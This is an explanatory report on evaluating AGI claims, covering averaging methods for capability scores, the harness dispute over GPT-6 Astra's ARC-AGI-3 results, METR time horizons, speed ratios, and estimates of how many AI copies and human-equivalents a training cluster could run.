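The total is an arithmetic mean. If we express each ability as a percentage of its own maximum, GPT-5's total is:

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) / 10 = 57

Full marks in mathematics therefore make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that mental abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one limits what a system can do with the others.

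A geometric mean, here the tenth root of the product of the ten numbers, penalizes weaknesses more heavily. One of GPT-5's ten numbers is zero, so its geometric mean is also zero.

Both averages belong to one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean at p = −1, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati averages M(p) over every p from −1 to 1 to get a coherence-based score, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

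Fourati's own table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% because he replaces each zero score with one millionth of the maximum, which keeps the mean from being zero. With the scores in the table above, which give GPT-5 a slightly lower total than his 58%, the same replacement gives about 15%. Replacing the zero with one billionth of the maximum would give about 8%, while a real memory score of 1% would give 39%. The geometric mean therefore depends heavily on a tiny value that nobody has measured, and this value also affects the coherence-based score.

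The two approaches differ most for a system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 90%, and its coherence-based score is a little under 40%. If the missing ability is memory storage, the lower figure seems closer to the truth. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. But if the missing ability is auditory processing, the lower figure is far too low, because a deaf person would lose most of those marks and still have general intelligence.

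Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since the two scales are unrelated and there is no reason to expect their percentages to match. The main disagreement is about which abilities are essential, which can't be resolved by choosing a formula for averaging scores.

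### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework avoids the problem by not producing a total score. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition.

Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and a third party should check the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people attempts the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty, and publish the ten percentages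 with their margins of error.

It is important that the system and the people it is compared with have the same tools. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz measures how well it searches, not what it remembers. Evaluators can turn off the search or let the people search too, depending on what they want to measure.

Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties would "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This understates the achievement. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten ((1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024). The faculties are correlated, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fall below the median on at least one.

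This is the better design for a regulator because it compares systems with measured human performance and shows directly when an ability is missing. But nobody can use all of it yet. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

The two frameworks also treat speed differently. Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten abilities and divide it into ten simple tasks, such as reading a passage, reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each got one point for reading, one for writing and one for arithmetic. A machine that read ten thousand times faster than a person would still get one point for reading. Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode. But ten quick tasks are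 weak evidence of how long it would need for a day's work.

The separate record of speed that Burnell and colleagues recommend is more informative. In their example, one system fixes a coding bug in one minute and another takes six hours. Both would get the same mark for the repair, but the speed record would show that the first was 360 times faster, which anyone judging risk needs to know. Neither framework includes the number of copies an operator can run.

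### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He mentioned that Astra can operate a user's computer, often at superhuman speed. In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on 7 September that "AGI has arrived".

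Both men have a commercial interest in the claim, since Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no longer affected the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

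### Two scores on one test

Brockman's main evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind Chollet's ARC tests. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

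ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness on the same games. In the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and used OpenAI's software to compress long conversations.

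The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this beat its best Standard result by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster overall, so a model's measured speed depends partly on its harness.

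OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solving all six levels of a game once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. On the official leaderboard, no frontier model had got past the first level of that game.

That seems a fair point for judging whether a product can match a person. People don't forget their train of thought after every move, so a harness that makes a model forget handicaps it. But the Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions too. Critics in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* object that the Provider Adapter is proprietary and that Astra's record scores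 rely on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's account supports the first complaint better than the second, because the features it describes manage memory rather than give hints about the games.

It is clearly wrong to compare scores from different harnesses. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

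In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This is good evidence of efficient learning in Chollet's sense, but not of speed, because the test counts actions rather than seconds. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations. ARC Prize said at the test's launch that a top score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested and a "meaningful step change" in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

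### Older tests and the ten tasks

The AGI Society compared the public evidence about Astra with tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. It concluded that no test is generally accepted. For the imitation game, and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models.

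Astra's results on newer tests are uneven. OpenAI reports scores of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line.

Marcus, in his response to Huang, pointed to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on for a public bet about the end of 2027. An AI would have to:

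- follow a new film, summarise it accurately and answer questions about the characters;
- do the same for a new novel;
- write engaging short biographies without inventing facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
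- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize;
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar;
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize;
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

Marcus and Brundage treat success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Three of the tasks require prize-winning work, so a system that could do only the other seven would fall short. Hardly any human could do eight. Passing therefore requires much more ability than an ordinary educated adult has, and failing would not show that a system is less capable than such a person.

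Some evidence about Astra is relevant to these tasks. ARC-AGI-3 resembles a simplified version of the video-game task, and OpenAI has used Astra to convert a long proof into a checkable form. But converting one proof doesn't show that Astra can convert "arbitrary" proofs, and nobody has published a graded attempt at all ten tasks.

### Researchers' views and a verdict by definition

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. A single such task that Astra reliably fails would confirm his prediction. He also said that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, doesn't think Astra has achieved AGI, because the term's definition isn't stable enough to judge it by. This is a good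 objection to Brockman's claim, but it applies equally to any confident claim that Astra is not AGI.

A commentary in Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself proves AGI has not arrived. This argument is weaker, because people who use different definitions would still disagree after a system had met some of those definitions.

Legg also rejected the claims in September 2026, telling the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI and that he was still "comfortable" with his forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By minimal AGI he means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and he expects it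 three to six years after minimal AGI, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports.

| Definition | Evidence about Astra | Verdict, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Nobody can calculate the score | None possible |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels | Met within these puzzle games, unproven outside them |
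| Hendrycks score | No published score | Not shown |
| Google DeepMind's profile | No published profile | Not shown |
| Levels of AGI | Outstanding at mathematics, but no comparison with skilled adults across a wide range of tasks | Competent AGI not shown |
| OpenAI's charter | Mixed results on practical computer work | Not shown |
| t-AGI | Strong results on many short tasks | Plausible for short deadlines, not shown for a month |
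| Marcus–Brundage tasks | No graded attempt at all ten | Not shown |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Legg's own judgement | Premature |

The claim that Astra is AGI is unproven under every main definition. It comes closest to being proven under Chollet's, but the organisation that ran that test declines to call Astra AGI. "Not shown" often means that nobody has run the test, so these verdicts could change even if Astra doesn't.

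Tests for AGI go out of date quickly. Todd argued earlier in 2026 that AI was not yet AGI partly because frontier models did worse than children at Pokémon. By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed.

The table offers little reassurance to a regulator worried about harm. Hendrycks and colleagues list several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including one that can run sophisticated cyberattacks on power grids and one that can engineer a pandemic.

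### Common errors

A test is contaminated if the developer has trained the model on the test's questions or very similar ones, because the score then partly measures recall. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or substituting similar ones. If a model gets 95% on the originals and 70% on reworded versions that people find equally hard, the lower figure is the better guide. Keeping the questions private also helps, but a tester who uses a company's own servers has to send the questions to that company. A developer can also train on thousands of home-made puzzles of the same type without seeing the private questions, which was Chollet's reason for distrusting skill as a measure.

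It is also easy to credit one model with another's result. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra formalised and checked it, though many readers will have taken it as further evidence about Astra. Failures can be misattributed too. Huxiu's commentary mentions a small San Francisco shop, run by an AI, that lost $62,000 in its first four months after falling behind on rent and approving staff leave too freely. The shop opened months before Astra's release, so earlier models presumably caused those losses.

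Averages can hide a missing ability within a single domain as well as across domains. GPT-5's moderate score of 6% for auditory processing combines full marks for recognising speech, two thirds for the quality of its own voice, and nothing for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm or judging music. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of those five parts would be close to zero. Either average would mislead someone deciding whether to use GPT-5 to transcribe meetings, for whom the speech recognition score would be more useful.

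## Measuring how much faster than a person a system works

People who say AI is thousands or millions of times faster than a person often don't say what they compared. They may mean hardware speed, the rate at which a model produces text, or the time it takes to finish a piece of work, and these give very different answers. Hardware speed gives some indication of what future machines might achieve, and the text rate shows how much output somebody would have to read. Only timing finished work shows how much faster a system is at a job.

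### Signals and words

Bostrom gets his ten-million-fold speed advantage for machines by comparing a neuron, which sends at most about 200 signals a second, with a processor's clock, which ticks about two billion times a second. But a model writing 100 tokens a second on chips with that clock speed would take 20 million ticks per token. A neuron at its top rate could send two signals in that time, and the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once. At most, the comparison suggests that minds much faster than ours are physically possible.

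The text rate is easier to relate to everyday experience. At three quarters of a word per token, 100 tokens a second is 4,500 words a minute. An adult reads silently at about 238 words a minute, so the model writes about 19 times as fast as a person reads. This comparison helps in judging whether anyone could follow the model's output as it appears.

A model can do a lot of thinking per token or very little, so the rate at which it produces tokens doesn't measure how fast it thinks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out any reasoning before its answer. The paper roughly estimates that Astra still succeeds about half the time on problems that take people around 15 to 40 minutes. Counting tokens would miss nearly all of the work Astra does on those problems.

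A system that writes less can also take longer to finish a task. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview with different amounts of reasoning before each action. On the low setting, the model wrote 1,598 tokens per task and took 492 seconds. On the medium setting, it wrote 4,125 tokens but took 268 seconds, and its score rose from 33.6% to 57.6%. With little reasoning, the agent kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations instead of typing it.

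### Timing finished work

The *speed ratio* avoids these problems. It is the time a skilled person needs for a task divided by the time the machine needs to do it at the same quality. A ratio of 10 means the machine is ten times as fast, and a ratio of 0.5 means it takes twice as long.

Machines often fail and have to try again, and somebody or something has to check whether the result is good. If the operator repeats a task until a run succeeds, the average speed ratio is approximately:

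R = H / (S + F × (1 − p)/p + C/p)

- H is the time the skilled person needs.
- S is the average length of a successful run, and F is the average length of a failed one.
- p is the share of runs that succeed. On average there are (1 − p)/p failures before a success, so one run in three succeeding means two failures.
- C is the time needed to check a run, whether or not it succeeded.

*ClawBench* (2026) reports human and machine times for 153 everyday online tasks. The median was 266 seconds for a person and 698 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, counting only the model's successful runs. The speed ratio is therefore about 266/698, or 0.38, which means the model took about 2.6 times as long as a person.

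The agent's failed runs had a median length of 540 seconds. Suppose that one run in three succeeds and that checking takes no time. If we treat the medians as averages, a finished task takes 698 + 2 × 540 = 1,778 seconds, and the ratio falls to 0.15, which means the agent takes almost seven times as long as the person. Starting several copies at once and keeping the first good result would shorten the wait but use more hardware.

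Failures can take longer than successes. In *BIABench* (2026), which tests agents on analyzing biological images, the worst runs took a median of 21 minutes, compared with 10 for the reasonably good ones. Timing only successful runs would leave out the slowest group.

The time a person spends checking a machine's work reduces its speed advantage most when the machine is fast. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and agents on work from a range of occupations. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time, a speed ratio of about 8.5. At that rate, an agent would finish an hour's task in seven minutes. If a person then spent 20 minutes checking the result, the total would be 27 minutes and the ratio would fall to 2.2. If half the runs also failed, and failures took just as long to run and check, the ratio would be 1.1. If an employer would also check a person's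 work, the calculation should add that checking time to H.

The formula assumes that each new attempt at a task has the same chance of success as the last, which is often false. METR found that on tasks taking an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who saw only the overall success rate of about 50% might plan on two attempts per task, but no number of attempts would have finished the tasks it always failed. It is better to calculate the ratio for tasks the system can do and to report separately the share it cannot do.

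### What limits one copy's speed

A language model has to generate its tokens one after another. For each token, the chips must read the model's *active weights* from memory. These are the weights the model uses for that token, which may be only a fraction of the total. Moving this data usually takes longer than doing the arithmetic.

Suppose that a model has 50 gigabytes of active weights, spread over eight chips that can each read 8 terabytes a second. Together they read 64 terabytes a second, so the ceiling is:

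64,000 GB per second / 50 GB per token = 1,280 tokens per second

That is 57,600 words a minute. A real system would be slower, because the chips also have to exchange results and read each copy's record of its conversation so far.

Engineers can raise the ceiling with faster memory, more chips or a smaller model. They can also have a small, fast model predict the next few tokens. The large model then checks them in one pass, so a single reading of its weights can yield several tokens. This helps much less when the text is hard to predict.

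Language models read much faster than they write, because all the words of a document are already there and the chips can process thousands of them in one pass through the weights. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models can take in several books in seconds. A system may therefore be thousands of times faster than a person at reading a contract but only a few times faster at negotiating one.

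Faster chips don't speed up the programs an agent uses. In the usual set-up for computer-use agents, Aggarwal and colleagues found a delay of about two or three seconds between an action and the next view of the screen. An agent that takes 30 actions therefore spends 60 to 90 seconds waiting, however fast its model runs. They built a version that cut the delay to between 2 and 28 milliseconds, but it could make agents slower overall because they had not learned to work with a computer that responded so quickly. Astra, for example, opened a "Save As" window and received a screenshot taken before the window appeared. The next screenshot, which showed the window, came 5.8 seconds later.

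### Fast copies or many copies

Reading 50 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one copy is wasteful, so operators use *batching*, in which the chips read the weights once to produce a token for each of many copies. Reading the weights takes no longer for a hundred copies than for one, as long as all the copies use the same weights. But the chips must also read each copy's record of its own conversation separately.

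The table continues the example with a record of 1 gigabyte per copy. The speeds are upper limits because they account only for the time needed to read memory. The last column assumes that the chips cost the same to run in every case.

| Copies sharing the chips | Data read for each round of tokens | Tokens per second, each copy | Tokens per second, all copies | Cost per token, relative to 1,000 copies |
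|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 1,255 | 1,255 | 49 |
| 10 | 60 GB | 1,067 | 10,667 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 150 GB | 427 | 42,667 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 GB | 61 | 60,952 | 1 |

Going from 1,000 copies to 10 makes each copy about 17 times faster, but the chips produce 83% less text and each token costs 5.7 times as much. Running a single copy is only slightly faster and costs far more per token. An operator with a million routine documents to process would choose to run 1,000 copies, while someone defending a network during an attack might pay more for speed.

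Someone could easily exaggerate what AI can do by multiplying the speed in the top row by the number of copies in the bottom row. The result would be about 1.25 million tokens a second, roughly 20 times what the chips can produce. Estimates of speed and number of copies have to describe the same hardware in the same arrangement.

Prices also vary between models for other reasons, so a high price is not a reliable sign of speed. Aggarwal and colleagues tested agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Astra's best score of 91.6% in about the same time, at 11 cents a task instead of 71. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 75.0% in 914 seconds for $7.39. Gemini cost $2.91 but scored 59.9%.

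More reasoning can improve a system's results but takes longer, and the gain for the added time varies. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra's highest tested setting took 35% longer and added 1.9 points. On the original OSWorld, raising Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning setting from low to medium nearly doubled the time, from 127 to 250 seconds, without improving the score. Reports of a speed ratio should therefore include the reasoning setting.

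### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon*, the most widely quoted measure of AI progress stated in hours, is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. People often mistake the time horizon for a speed or for how long an agent can work alone. The agent might take five minutes on a two-hour task, which is 24 times the expert's speed, or five hours, which is 0.4 times, and its time horizon would be the same either way.

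The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR has to estimate the length of some tasks.

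An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has this form:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If h is two hours and b = 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon would be half an hour.

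METR uses a task's length as a stand-in for its difficulty. A typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another fault. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

The trend in time horizons shows how quickly AI is becoming able to do harder work of this kind. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. This trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves rose by 28–47% when the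 analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out.

However, the same proportional increase in human time may not always add the same difficulty for machines. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the machines hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period when time horizons double rapidly could partly reflect an easy stretch of the scale.

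The horizon also depends on the type of work. A note from METR (2026) on the original paper's limitations reports that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. It adds that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can delegate every task shorter than X hours, because some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.

Results inside companies suggest shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. That would put their 50% horizon at around two or three hours. By May, METR had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such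 data that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice. He is right that one can't read the chart as a forecast for all research, but METR had said that its tasks were tidier than most jobs. A single horizon for "real work" would be misleading too, because OpenAI's success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), addresses part of this gap. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, so a speed ratio for that task would be meaningless, however quickly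 the models produced them.

METR says that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. Agents write code quickly, and they take fewer actions because they look up less and often get a program right on the first try. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with the company running the model and how the agent is set up.

### Where machines are faster and where they are slower

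"Several times faster" is a reasonable starting point for software, but not for all computer work. *ComponentBench* (2026) timed agents on small tasks in graphical interfaces. The fastest setup took 3.7 times as long as a person. The slowest took 21.5 times as long, averaging 71.8 seconds on the tasks it completed, which would have taken a person three or four seconds. These were small, cheap models, so the leading ones may do better.

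| Work | Machine's time compared with a person's | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Work from various occupations, in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* | 88.3% less | 8.5 |
| Software tasks, in METR's tests | "Several times faster" | No exact figure |
| Everyday online tasks, Sonnet 4.6 in *ClawBench* | 2.6 times as long | 0.38 |
| Small interface tasks, fastest arrangement in *ComponentBench* | 3.7 times as long | 0.27 |
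| Small interface tasks, slowest arrangement in *ComponentBench* | 21.5 times as long | 0.05 |

These figures cover only successful work and leave out checking, so they overstate the machines' speed advantage. They also come from different models, some more than a year old. Even so, the top and bottom rows differ by more than a hundredfold, so one number can't describe how fast "AI" works.

Much of the difference seems to come from how often the agent has to stop and look at the screen. It may write a two-hundred-line program in one pass, but filling in an online form may take thirty separate decisions, each requiring a new screenshot and another request to the model. A person can see the result of a click almost immediately and correct the next movement without much thought.

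*Realtime-Bench* (2026) tested this in situations that keep changing while the player thinks. In its games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds per action. But on timed web tasks, Astra succeeded 52.2% of the time and people only 7.3%. *Realtime-Bench* attributes this to people needing longer to understand unfamiliar rules, while agents could use the detailed instructions almost at once. An agent that takes several seconds per click can therefore still beat a person when most of the work is reading and understanding.

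## Estimating how many copies can run at once

The total work an operator can get from a model depends on how many copies it can run and how fast each one runs. A company that has just trained a large model already has the hardware to run a great many copies, because training a model and using it involve much of the same computation.

During training, the chips pass text forward through the network, then work backwards through it to calculate how each weight should change. When someone uses the finished model, the chips do only the forward pass. Both jobs need fast arithmetic, a lot of memory and quick links between chips, so hardware bought for one can do the other. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* gives the example of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, whose entire capacity Anthropic agreed to use.

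### From a training run to a number of copies

Suppose a model has N active weights and its developer trains it on D tokens. Passing one token forward takes about 2N operations, because the chips do one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as many, which makes 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run. Writing a token later takes only the forward pass, or 2N. In the time the training took, the same hardware could therefore write:

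6ND / 2N = 3D tokens

N cancels out. A larger model takes more work per token, but it also needed more hardware to train.

If D is 30 trillion, the hardware could generate 90 trillion tokens. Over a 100-day training run, that is about 10.4 million tokens a second. If each copy generates 100 tokens a second, about 104,000 copies can run at once.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a similar calculation for GPT-4, which *Counting AGIs* sets out. He assumed 500 billion weights, 20 training tokens per weight and a 115-day training run. On those assumptions, the training hardware could generate about 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at his slower pace of 10 tokens a second. *Counting AGIs* gives the training compute as 2ND, which leaves out the backward pass, but Davidson's numbers fit 6ND.

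### Correcting the estimate

Chips do less arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train, because they spend much of the time reading weights from memory. The figure of 104,000 copies ignores this difference. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that chips running models do only 5% to 30% of the arithmetic they are capable of. If chips manage 40% in training and 10% in generation, the estimate falls to a quarter, or 26,000 copies. With training still at 40%, Epoch's full range gives 13,000 to 78,000 copies.

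Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts problems and the developer strengthens whatever led to success, can raise the estimate. The 6ND formula leaves out this stage because it covers only the D tokens of text. If reinforcement learning takes as much computing as the rest of the training and the developer fits both into the same 100 days, it needs twice the hardware and can then run twice as many copies. If the developer instead uses the same chips for another 100 days, the estimate doesn't change. Developers seldom publish how they divide the work, so this correction is mostly guesswork.

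Long contexts lower the estimate again, because an agent's record of its work grows as it works. In the last section's example, eight chips ran 1,000 copies at 61 tokens a second when each copy's record took up 1 gigabyte. With 10-gigabyte records, the same chips could run only 100 copies at that speed.

Long records are normal for agents. More than 85% of the agent tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, are text the model has already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Storing the processed text avoids repeating the arithmetic but takes up memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, finds that long agent conversations force operators to move some of these records to slower memory. Epoch's low utilisation figures already include some of this loss, so combining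 the worst case for both would count some of the loss twice.

Finally, the operator has other uses for its chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025 and the rest for training and experiments. Much of that 44% served paying customers. An operator with spare chips may also prefer to train a better model, an option that Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, raises in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*.

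| Correction | Illustrative assumption | Copies left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chips equally busy in training and generation | 104,000 |
| Lower utilisation | 10% instead of 40% | 26,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Doubles the hardware | 52,000 |
| Long contexts | Halve the output | 26,000 |
| Other uses | Take half the hardware | 13,000 |

An operator could also get more hardware than it trained on. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, so a company with enough money might be able to rent far more. The training hardware is a reasonable guide to what a developer can use immediately, but not an upper limit.

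### From copies to human-equivalents

Thirteen thousand copies are not the same as 13,000 employees. To convert one into the other:

W = n × R × (m/40) × p

- W is the number of full-time workers who would do the same amount of work.
- n is the number of copies.
- R is the speed ratio, here measured on successful runs only, so that failures don't count twice.
- m is the number of hours a copy works per week, and 40 is the number a person works.
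- p is the share of runs that succeed. The formula treats failed runs as taking as long as successful ones, and leaves out checking.

If 13,000 copies work around the clock (168 hours a week) with a speed ratio of 5 and a success rate of 50%, they are equivalent to about 137,000 workers. The table changes one assumption at a time. The speed ratios come from *ClawBench* and *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, and the success rates are the lowest and highest that OpenAI reported for its research tasks.

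| Change | Human-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 137,000 |
| Speed ratio of 0.38 | 10,000 |
| Speed ratio of 8.5 | 232,000 |
| 40 hours a week, because a person has to approve each step | 32,500 |
| Success rate of 25% | 68,000 |
| Success rate of 79% | 216,000 |
| 104,000 copies, with none of the corrections | 1.1 million |

The estimate ranges from about 1,200 workers, if every assumption takes its least favourable value in the table, to 2.9 million, if every assumption takes its most favourable value. Anyone who quotes a single number should therefore say which task it applies to. For a task the system never completes, the number of human-equivalents is zero, however many copies run.

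Giving each copy more tokens per second doesn't raise the total work done, because the same hardware then runs fewer copies. A higher speed ratio raises the total only if it comes from something else, such as needing fewer tokens for the same task.

### Why published estimates differ

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made one of the best-known estimates in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposed that training the first human-level system would take 10^30 operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used in training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each.

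Karnofsky's number is so large because he assumed a training run, in about 2036, that would take some 2,000 times as much computing as Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. He also divided total operations by operations per second, which gives the total running time of all the copies rather than how many run at once. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could run over a billion copies at a time, but in 100 days those copies would do about as much work as 300 million copies would do in a year.

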